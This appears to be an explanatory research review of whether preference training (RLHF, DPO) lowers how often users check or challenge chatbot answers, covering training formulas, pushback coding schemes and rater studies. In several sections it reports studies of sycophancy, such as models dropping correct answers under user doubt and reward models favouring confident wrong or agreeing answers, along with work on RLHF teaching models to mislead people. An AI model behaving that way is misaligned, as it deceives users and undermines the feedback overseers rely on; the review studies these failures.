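# Does preference training reduce how often users push back on model answers?

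## The question and how preference training works

Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot. Developers collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, then adjust a language model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, and most leading chatbots have since used it in some form. People like the resulting answers, but it is harder to establish whether they also question them less.

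Suppose someone asks a chatbot when applications for a grant close. It answers that, according to the agency's official notice, they close on Monday, but the notice says Friday. The user replies "Great, can you help with the cover letter?" and misses the deadline. A more cautious user might have asked where the notice gives that date. That would be a check, which asks for the basis of an answer without proposing a different one. A user with the notice open might have replied that the date is wrong, which would be a challenge. Pushback means checks and challenges together. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), from which this example is adapted, found pushback in 28.7% of 368,644 real replies to checkable claims or recommendations. The question is whether preference training lowers that share, and whether it does so by more than better answers would justify.

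### How preference training works

A language model is first trained to predict text, which alone makes it a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had just been trained on web text, continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Developers address this problem with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model prompts paired with good answers and train it to predict those answers piece by piece. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which later work treats as canonical. Contractors wrote the sample answers, and the training set covered about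 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect comparisons between answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues had their team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When a prompt came from a customer, they also had to infer what the customer had wanted.

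To turn verdicts into something a training algorithm can maximise, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the gap between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the answers raters chose are the likely winners. The formula does not include raters' reasons, so an answer chosen because it sounds correct earns its reward in the same way as one chosen because it is correct.

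In the last step the chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score higher. Left to itself this would go wrong, because the chatbot would drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

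KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the price of moving, so a larger β keeps the chatbot closer to where it began. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as follows:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

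The new probability of answer y to prompt x is its probability under the starting model, π₀, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so the new probabilities add up to one.

Preference training can turn a moderate preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost always. Suppose the starting model gives a hedged answer 70% of the time and an assured one 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the assured one a single point higher, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. The assured answer's share then rises to 54% with β at 1, 76% with β at 0.5, and 98% with β at 0.2.

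Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the probabilities, as r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Z is a sum over every possible answer, which takes a lot of computation even to estimate. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. The chance that one answer beats another can then be written entirely in terms of the probabilities of the chatbot and its starting model, so developers can train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the chatbot ranks the pair the wrong way round. The chatbot's answers still pick up whatever raters favoured, and researchers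 can inspect the reward by calculating it from the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Preference training is now one stage among several. Lambert lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems in areas such as maths or coding, without preference judgements. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, used roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 verifiable prompts. DeepSeek mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models in the final training stage of R1, its reasoning model, and several labs now train specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a raw text predictor with a finished chatbot therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. Isolating the effect of preference training requires checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same model from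 just before and just after that stage.

### From raters to users

For preference training to reduce pushback, four things have to happen in a row:

1. Raters favour some feature of answers, such as an assured tone.
2. The reward model learns to score that feature highly.
3. The chatbot's answers acquire more of it.
4. Users who meet the feature push back less.

If any link fails, the effect does not occur. There is little doubt that raters have such preferences. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views.

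The theory is firmest for the two middle links. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses them for one feature, agreement with a user's false belief, but most of the algebra holds for any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The reward model can learn to favour the feature only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other lacks it. Even if answers with the feature win most of those pairs, they may end up with a lower average reward if their rare losses are by large enough margins.

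Training then makes the feature more common exactly when answers with it have a larger average exponential factor than answers without it. When training pushes only gently towards high reward, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but when it pushes hard, a few answers with extreme scores can determine the result. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here, so a larger value in their formulas means a harder push.) Training can change the feature's frequency only slightly if the starting model shows it almost always or almost never. These results assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

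No theorem guarantees that users will push back less on the answers raters prefer, because that depends on how people behave. A rater is paid to choose among several answers shown side by side, while a user usually sees one answer, has a need of their own, and may know the subject better than the rater did. A feature that raters prefer could even increase pushback. For example, raters may like an answer that links to its sources, but those links also make its claims easier to dispute.

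*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the reward that training maximises. As training increases the reward, people's approval of answers can rise even if correctness does not. A lack of pushback is also different from approval, since a user can doubt an answer and leave without saying so.

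### Three reasons why pushback could fall

Suppose pushback does fall after preference training. Three different changes could explain it, and only one of them is a worry about scrutiny.

Preference training may reduce pushback by making answers right more often. Users would then have fewer errors to catch, and that drop in pushback would not be a problem. On tasks where the answer should have drawn only on material in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was trained from. That improvement reflects the contractors' sample answers as well as their comparisons.

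Preference training may reduce pushback by making answers agree with users more. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems with chatbots. One participant brought a mistaken theory about a machine-learning task to the less agreeable of two chatbots, which corrected it. The participant dismissed the correction, left the suggested fixes out of the code, and later rated the chatbot's reliability as low. If the chatbot had endorsed the theory, the participant would have had nothing to dispute, despite being just as ready to argue.

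Or users may scrutinise equally doubtful answers less. This is suppressed scrutiny, and it is the effect in question.

Preference training could reduce pushback by making wrong answers less common or by making users less likely to challenge them. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, and users push back on 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Overall pushback is then 19%. If training reduces wrong answers to 20% and users push back at the same rates as before, overall pushback drops to 16%. It also drops to 16% if 30% of answers are still wrong but users now push back on only 30% of those. Without a record of which answers were wrong, researchers cannot tell from a chat log which change occurred.

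Counting pushback only on wrong answers helps, but a better model may also make subtler mistakes, which anyone would find hard to spot. "Equally doubtful" answers therefore have to make the same claim, with the same clues available to the user. Their wording and tone should be allowed to differ, because training could have changed them. But if training taught a chatbot to sound sure only when it was right, users would have good reason to check its confident answers less, and that part of the drop in pushback would be justified.

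### How this differs from sycophancy

Much of the related research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered hydrogen when asked for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate. When the prompt added that the user thought it was nitrogen but wasn't sure, GPT-4 confirmed nitrogen. Shapira and colleagues found a similar bias toward agreement in public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of test prompts containing a user's mistaken view, answers that agreed with the view scored higher on average than answers that corrected it.

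Both findings concern model behaviour. Researchers wrote the prompts and scored the outputs, and no user had to react to them. Suppressed scrutiny concerns the reader's behaviour, and it can occur with or without sycophancy. Sycophancy can also occur when the user does question an answer. In another test, Sharma and colleagues had a simulated user tell the assistant that its answer didn't seem right and ask whether it was sure. GPT-4, which had correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, apologised and switched to India. The grant applicant, by contrast, accepted a wrong answer without any sycophancy from the chatbot, because they had no view about the deadline for it to agree with.

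Sycophancy gives users less reason to object, because the model already agrees with them, and they may not notice this happening. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, half of the 24 participants noticed no difference between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Sycophancy can also make pushback useless. When users objected to correct answers from Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, it wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Users who get an apology whether or not the answer was wrong learn nothing by objecting and might reasonably stop, though it is a guess that any do so for this reason.

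### Why pushback matters

Pushback is often a user's last chance to catch an error before acting on it. A user's sense of how the conversation went is a poor way to detect errors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that users tended to rate conversations well even when they appeared to have taken on false beliefs from the assistant. The ratings cover whole conversations, so they don't measure what users thought of the false claims, but they are consistent with users not having noticed them.

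Users also push back so rarely that there is little pushback for preference training to reduce. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of on-screen risk warnings, participants directly questioned or corrected only 8.7% of the chatbot turns that the system flagged when the warnings were hidden.

Developers also need pushback to help evaluate their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that, on prompts where users had flagged errors, the new model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a separate section on such cases. Users' reactions can also be used in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that chooses which model answers is trained partly on when users switch models.

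A collection of flagged prompts contains only the errors that someone noticed and reported. If a more assured style keeps users from noticing some errors, those errors never enter the collection, and the next model can score better on a test built from it while still making them.

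## Deciding what counts as pushback and counting it

Users who think an answer is wrong do not always say so directly, so anyone counting pushback in chat logs needs to know what other forms disagreement takes. The best guide is conversation analysis, in which researchers transcribe recorded talk and work out how each turn responds to the one before.

### How people disagree

In 1977 Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described what they called repair, the way people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing and understanding. They found that listeners usually let speakers correct themselves and seldom supply the correction outright. A listener who notices a mistake tends to wait a moment, then point out the problem ("Monday?") and let the speaker fix it.

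Anita Pomerantz found a similar pattern for disagreement in 1984. People tend to agree at once and in plain words, but they delay and soften disagreement by pausing, saying "well", or first agreeing with part of what they heard. Conversation analysts call agreement the "preferred" response in such cases. The word refers to the usual form of the turn, not to the preferences in preference training.

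Both findings make pushback harder to spot in text. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may want reassurance or may already know that the answer is wrong, so checks and challenges are hard to tell apart. Text also loses the pause that can signal pushback. WildChat, a public collection of conversations shared by people in exchange for free use of OpenAI's models, has timestamps, but they mark when the chatbot finished each answer. The gap between two answers therefore includes the time the chatbot took to write the second one.

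*I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) applies conversation analysis to 24 WildChat conversations in which a user pursued a chatbot's error over several turns. One user corrected a fact about an asteroid by asking "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another typed the name of a hymn in capitals after the chatbot had guessed it wrongly three times. Erdal chose conversations with long disputes, so they show what forms pushback can take but not how common each form is.

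Searching for particular words finds only some of these disputes. Erdal first searched for turns that opened with words such as "no" or "actually", or had "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence. Among 97,729 English conversations, this search found four disputes of the kind the study needed. A search for two chatbot apologies in a row found 19 more. But counting apologies would be a poor way to compare checkpoints, because preference training may change how readily a chatbot apologises. The count could then change even if users behaved as before.

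### What a challenge can target

Users can also object to different things about the same answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) drew on conversation analysis to sort challenges into six types. They wrote the examples below themselves to test how chatbots respond.

| Type | What the user disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of the claim | "That's completely false." |
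| Evidence or source | The grounds for it | "That's baseless." |
| Competence | The chatbot's knowledge or ability | "Your reasoning is flawed." |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with what experts accept | "That contradicts standard interpretations." |
| Role | The chatbot's right to advise | "You're not qualified to advise on this." |
| Accountability | The harm it could do | "That advice could cause real harm." |

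All six are challenges, but some are better evidence than others that a user has caught an error. Someone who tells a chatbot that it isn't qualified to give legal advice may be objecting to a correct answer. Coders should record what each challenge objects to, so researchers can separately count objections to an answer's truth or evidence.

Alnasser and colleagues also wrote each challenge at three strengths. The mild version of a factual correction is "I don't think that's quite right", which makes the same criticism as "That's completely false". Coders should treat the two alike, or they will be measuring politeness. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which has a codebook for chatbots' responses to users' mistakes, counts hedged phrases such as "possibly an oversimplification" as indirect pushback. Coders of user turns could do the same.

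### A coding procedure

The unit to code is one answer and what the user does next. In the earlier grant example, the answer is the chatbot's statement that applications close on Monday.

| Code | What the user does next | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | "Put that in my calendar, please." | The user goes ahead on the basis of the answer. |
| Check | "Where does the notice say that?" | The user asks for grounds and offers no other date. |
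| Challenge | "The notice says Friday." | The user offers a rival answer. |
| Repair | "I meant the travel grant." | The user corrects the chatbot's reading of the question. |
| Reformulation | "What is the last day I can apply?" | The user asks the same question in other words. |
| Silent departure | Doubts the date, looks it up on the agency's website and never comes back | There is no turn to code. |

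The procedure below starts from the codebook that Biswas and Lin used for checks and challenges, and adds the other codes:

1. See whether the answer makes a claim or recommendation that someone could check. If it doesn't, set it aside.
2. If there is no reply, record that the conversation ended. Only outside evidence, such as a survey or a browser record, can show whether the user left satisfied or in doubt.
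3. If the reply disputes the answer or offers a rival to it, code a challenge, even if it is phrased as a question or the user's correction is mistaken.
4. If it asks for a source, grounds or confirmation, code a check.
5. If it corrects the chatbot's understanding of the request, code a repair. If it only restates the request, code a reformulation.
6. If it builds on the answer, code acceptance. A question about how to carry out the chatbot's advice belongs here.

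Some replies fit none of these. Biswas and Lin treat a bare "ok" or "no" as too ambiguous to classify when the context doesn't make its meaning clear.

Many replies do more than one thing. "Thanks, but the notice says Friday. Where did you get Monday?" contains thanks, a challenge and a check. Biswas and Lin's rule ranks challenges above checks and checks above acceptance, so this reply counts once, as a challenge. It is safer to store every code that applies and use the ranking only when a table needs one code per reply. For example, "I meant the travel grant, and your date is wrong anyway" is both a repair and a challenge, and a coder who recorded only the repair would lose the pushback.

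Repairs need checking even when the turn contains nothing else. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined 40 turns where a simulated user told the chatbot that it had misread the request. In 19 of them, the user was simply insisting on the original request in other words. The proportion may not hold for real people, because the users were simulated and an AI model read the turns, but the result does show that "I meant" can introduce an objection.

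### How often users repair and restart

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted repairs and reformulations in three collections of conversations. It used 55,344 chatbot conversations from WildChat and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, it used 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a crowdsourced collection in which a person played the assistant.

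GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns using written definitions and examples. To test its labels, three of the researchers coded 108 messages from 30 conversations by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a speaker was asking what something meant or asking for more. After discussing the cases and coding them again, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74 on repairs and 0.78 on reformulations. Those scores are rough because the test set had only 10 repairs and 11 reformulations.

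In the two chatbot collections, users repaired in 18% of their turns and reformulated in 5%. In MultiWOZ the figures were 3% and 4%, so nearly all of the difference is in repair. Chatbots may misunderstand people more than people do, but these figures don't establish that, because MultiWOZ contains crowdsourced conversations with a role-played assistant rather than real requests. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult.

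Shaikh and colleagues also looked for restarts, in which a user abandons a conversation and tries again in a new one. Only WildChat has user identifiers, so they checked whether each session from its repeat users opened by repairing or rewording an instruction from the previous 30 minutes. This happened in 10.7% of sessions. They describe this as higher than the rate of repair within conversations, which seems inconsistent with their own figure of 18%. The two figures aren't comparable in any case, because 10.7% is a share of sessions and 18% is a share of turns.

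None of these figures measures pushback. A user who says "I meant the travel grant" has not questioned whether the date is right. Preference training might well reduce repairs by making chatbots better at working out what users want. A study that counted repairs as pushback would then report less scrutiny when there had only been fewer misunderstandings.

### Why published rates differ so much

*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users give critical feedback in about 4% of conversations, based on WildFeedback, a dataset built from about a million ChatGPT conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports it in more than half of users' later turns, though that figure includes a little praise. Both figures can be right, because one is a share of conversations and the other a share of later turns.

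Reported pushback rates differ partly because studies use different denominators. Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is a share of replies to checkable claims or recommendations. The same pushback is about 22% of all the replies they labelled. Counting by conversation changes the result again, because a conversation with ten objections counts once. Counting by turn gives more weight to long, troubled conversations, because problems tend to persist. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found that a turn had a 12% chance of addressing a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, but a 30% chance when the previous user turn had also done so.

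Definitions also differ. Liu and colleagues count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, because it implies that the first answer fell short. The same request would be coded as acceptance under the procedure above, because the user disputes nothing.

The people differ too. Liu and colleagues combined WildChat with logs from a site where visitors compare chatbots and vote for the better answer. Those visitors came to look for faults, and a wrong answer had little effect on them. Someone using a chatbot to meet a deadline has more at stake but less time to check the answer.

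The most useful figure for measuring how preference training affects pushback is the error-conditional pushback rate, the share of wrong answers that users check or challenge. The denominator should include wrong answers that got no reply. Most studies of chat logs cannot calculate this rate because nobody has established which answers were wrong.

### What the logs miss

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked people to review their recent conversations, mark the answers that had dissatisfied them and explain what they did next. After filtering, they had 377 such answers, all produced by GPT-3.5 and reported by 94 people. In 34.4% of the reactions they coded, the user did nothing to resolve the problem, and some users ended the conversation. In another 38.4%, the user stated the request in more detail. Only 15.3% of reactions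 came close to pushback, with the user pointing out an error, supplying a correction or hint, or asking for confirmation.

Only 16% of the complaints were about accuracy. Most were about other problems, such as the chatbot missing the point or giving a shallow answer, so we can't conclude that a third of doubts go unspoken. When accuracy was the problem, users were more likely to point out the error than to reword the request. Participants also chose which conversations to submit and may have remembered the more annoying ones best.

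Users who rated their understanding of language models as high pointed out or questioned errors in 18.7% of their reactions, compared with 6.1% for those who rated it low. If a new model attracts less experienced users, pushback could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to its training.

The 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* gave several reasons for not objecting. Some found it quicker to fix the answer themselves. Others started again or tried a different chatbot. Some could see an answer was wrong but struggled to explain why, and several inexperienced users had not realised they could give feedback. Interviews with so few people cannot show how common each reason is.

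One of Erdal's examples shows that pushback can be hard to recognise in a log. A user asked for a paragraph about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment, but the chatbot wrote instead about a woman sterilised without her consent. The user typed the name of the case again, got the same story, and 29 seconds later made the same request in a new conversation. The user started correcting the chatbot only in that second conversation, three times in a row. When a later paragraph invented a disagreement between the patient and her parents, the user asked for a rewrite that left the family out. A coder who saw only that request would take it for an ordinary edit.

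Researchers can recover some of this by linking sessions from the same user, as Shaikh and colleagues did. They cannot recover visits to other websites, and Biswas and Lin's data do not even record whether users clicked on an answer's sources.

Leaving out model answers that get no reply can also make training appear to reduce pushback when it hasn't. Suppose 100 users each get a wrong answer. Thirty push back, 50 carry on and 20 leave without replying. Among the 80 who reply, the pushback rate is 37.5%. Now suppose that with a friendlier checkpoint, ten of the users who would have left stay and say thanks. The rate drops to 33%, although the same 30 people still object. The pushback rate across all 100 wrong answers is 30% in both cases.

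### Correcting for classifier errors

Researchers cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so they use a model to flag those that are pushback. They evaluate the model by its precision, the share of flagged replies that are pushback, and its recall, the share of all pushback that it flags.

Huang's classifier offers figures for a worked example. About 88% of the turns it flagged had human labels marking them as negative feedback, and it found about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. Suppose a classifier with precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.45 flags 10% of replies. Out of 1,000 replies it flags 100, of which 88 are real pushback. Those 88 are only 45% of the total, so the true number is 88 / 0.45, or about 196:

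true rate = observed rate × precision / recall = 0.10 × 0.88 / 0.45 ≈ 0.196

The true rate is nearly 20%, about twice the classifier's figure. This shows how the correction works, but it is not an estimate for any real set of conversations, because Huang's two figures come from different datasets and negative feedback is a broader category than pushback.

Many studies cannot make this correction because they have not measured recall. Biswas and Lin had one person review a sample of replies under each label, which gave a precision of 0.89 for checks and 0.92 for challenges. The reviewer rejected 19% of the sampled acceptances. Some of those may have been missed pushback, but the published figures do not show how many.

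Researchers also cannot assume that a classifier performs equally well on all kinds of text. Liu and colleagues tested one on short excerpts that all ended in feedback, and it caught 69% of the feedback. On full conversations, it caught 36%. Its precision fell from 100% to 61%, but the 100% means little because a test containing only feedback cannot produce false positives.

Precision also changes with the amount of pushback. If users object less, false alarms make up a larger share of what the classifier flags. To compare two checkpoints it is therefore better to use the false-alarm rate, f, which is the share of other replies that the classifier wrongly flags:

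observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × f

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (recall − f)

In the worked example, 12 of the 804 other replies are false alarms, so f is about 1.5%, and the second formula again gives a true rate of nearly 20%.

Now suppose users push back on exactly 20% of answers both before and after preference training. The trained chatbot is more courteous, and so are its users, who write "hmm, isn't it Friday?" where they used to write "wrong". The classifier's recall drops from 0.60 to 0.45, while false alarms stay at 1.5%. Only the wording of the pushback has changed, but the observed rate falls by almost a quarter, from 13.2% to 10.2%. Correcting both figures with the same recall of 0.45 makes the apparent drop larger, giving estimates of 27% before training and 20% after.

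This could also happen if training makes answers longer, because the classifier may be given only part of an answer and fail to detect that the user is disputing something in the rest. Biswas and Lin had to allow for shortened answers in their analysis.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring recall separately for each checkpoint, using hand-coded random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies. Preferably, the coders don't know which checkpoint produced the answer. The unflagged sample has to be large. In the worked example, 108 of the 900 unflagged replies (12%) are missed pushback. A sample of 500 unflagged replies would contain about 60 such cases, and the estimate of the true pushback rate would still be uncertain by roughly plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference of two or three points between checkpoints would take several thousand hand-coded replies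 from each, so in a small experiment researchers may as well code every reply by hand.

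## Finding out what raters reward

Counting how often users push back can show a drop after preference training, but not that raters contributed to it. Researchers have studied what raters favour besides correctness, and what reward models learn from them, mostly by comparing answers that differ in one feature to see which is rated higher.

### What a rater sees and does

Raters usually choose between two answers quickly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowd workers 30 pence to score the overall quality of two answers. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than a minute and a half. The instructions told workers to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, paid a dollar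 for one comparison with a written reason, and expected it to take three or four minutes.

Some teams that build reward models give raters more time than those research studies did. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes 29 professional raters who each made about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about one every 12 minutes. They could use any tools to check facts.

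In the grant example, even a careful rater doesn't learn whether the applicant missed the deadline or came back to dispute the date. The dataset records only which answer the rater preferred, so it contains no pushback. Someone who chose the more assured answer as a rater might still, as a user, have asked where the date came from. Studies of raters can therefore show what training rewards, but not that users will push back less.

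Some raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these raters reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in their own prompt.

Raters can also be careless. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random. Random answers would mostly add noise to the reward, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters are biased in particular directions. Across two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements concerned values, on which many people have no settled opinion, so the figure may not apply to judgements of tone.

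### Features that win comparisons

Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public collection of helpfulness comparisons. The labels recorded how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and authority. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those labels. It predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

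No single feature had a large effect. The strongest raised an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 56%, other things being equal. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features in every version of the analysis, and an authoritative tone was nearly as predictive in the main version. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

The same team also ran an experiment on 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowd workers compared an answer that explained the mistake with one that argued for it. They had no internet access, and they were not the people who had stated the misconceptions. To make the test hard, the team used the misleading answer that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. Workers usually chose the correction, but did so less often on harder misconceptions.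 On the hardest ones, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored the misleading answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), the reward model scored the misleading answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

Raters can also miss errors because of an answer's tone. Hosking and colleagues instructed five chatbots to answer cautiously or with authority, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowd workers, who could not see these instructions, marked factual errors in the answers and were asked to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves.

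| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors most often in assertive answers, while the crowd workers found them least often there. The rate at which crowd workers found errors was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but only about one eleventh of it for assertive answers. The researchers knew what they were testing. Their sample also had only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their error rates is based on roughly six to fifteen errors.

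Of all the rater studies, this one comes closest to showing that wording can suppress scrutiny, because people looking for errors found fewer when the wording was confident. But it didn't test users, who aren't paid to look for errors. The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

A separate group of workers tended to give more assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68). Assertiveness may not have caused the higher scores, since better answers may also seem more assertive. In another set of 900 answers, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. Errors lowered it more when the same worker had checked for them before scoring, so developers might get better judgements just by asking raters to check for errors first.

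Raters might prefer assured answers because they like certainty or because they dislike doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found more evidence that raters dislike doubt. They searched four public collections of comparisons for hedges, such as "I'm not sure", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 4.47% of winning texts and 5.02% of losing ones, and expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in winning texts (2.72% against 2.95%). Plain statements, which contain neither, did best. The differences are small, and hedges may accompany poorer answers, so raters could have been reacting to the rest of the text.

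A reward model trained on these collections had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain openings and hedges corresponds to plain openings winning 99.7% of comparisons. This figure is a poor guide to full answers because the model scored only openings, such as "I think it's", but the bias against hedges was in the same direction as the raters'.

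Raters have also favoured length. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose as answers got longer, until the answers became repetitive.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

The earlier example of hedged and assured answers showed that training can amplify a preference. It can do so even when the preference is mild. Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers, one confident and one hedged, and choose the confident one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula its reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Putting that gap into the formula for the trained chatbot's probabilities gives a simple rule for the odds of a confident answer:

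odds after training = odds before training × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If the chatbot starts out confident half the time, its odds of being confident are 1 to 1. With β at 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the chatbot is confident 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred confident answers. With β at 0.5, it is confident 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds by nearly 58, and it is confident about 98% of the time. At that setting, even a chatbot that started out confident 10% of the time would end up at 86%.

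This calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' odds exactly, that the answers differ only in confidence, that confidence raises the reward by the same amount on every prompt, and that training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and drift. Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, and the value 0.1 is illustrative, not a particular product's setting.

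Raters also reward accuracy, which can outweigh their preference for confident answers. Suppose the two rewards add up. On an easy question, raters might choose a right answer over an equally confident wrong one 80% of the time, which makes accuracy worth 1.39 points. A hedged right answer then beats a confident wrong one by 0.98 points, so training favours the right answer.

On a hard question, raters might identify the right answer only 55% of the time, which makes accuracy worth 0.20 points. The confident wrong answer then scores 0.20 points higher than the hedged right one. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, training would make it choose the wrong one 89% of the time. In this example, the confident wrong answer scores higher whenever raters identify the right answer less than 60% of the time. If the chatbot has no right answer to give, accuracy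 can't offset the reward for confidence, so training favours a confident mistake over a hedged one, even though users most need a reason to check in these cases.

### What newer reward models have learned

Most of the findings so far rely on data and models from 2023 or earlier. More recent studies give reason to doubt that reward models reproduce raters' odds.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that each exaggerated one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattering agreement. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. Four open reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. A strong reward model tended to favour the exaggerated features (average correlation with its choices +0.36), while people, if anything, mildly disliked them (−0.12).

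In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data, raters chose answers formatted as lists over answers without lists 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon over answers without it 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen those answers for other reasons, such as more complete content, but the reward model can still learn to score jargon higher. A feature can therefore spread through training even if raters wouldn't choose it on its own.

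If preference training made answers vaguer, users could push back less because they would have fewer claims to challenge. For example, a user can look up a claim about how much exercise lowers blood pressure, but will find almost nothing to dispute in "Exercise supports health." A pushback rate based only on replies to checkable claims could miss this change.

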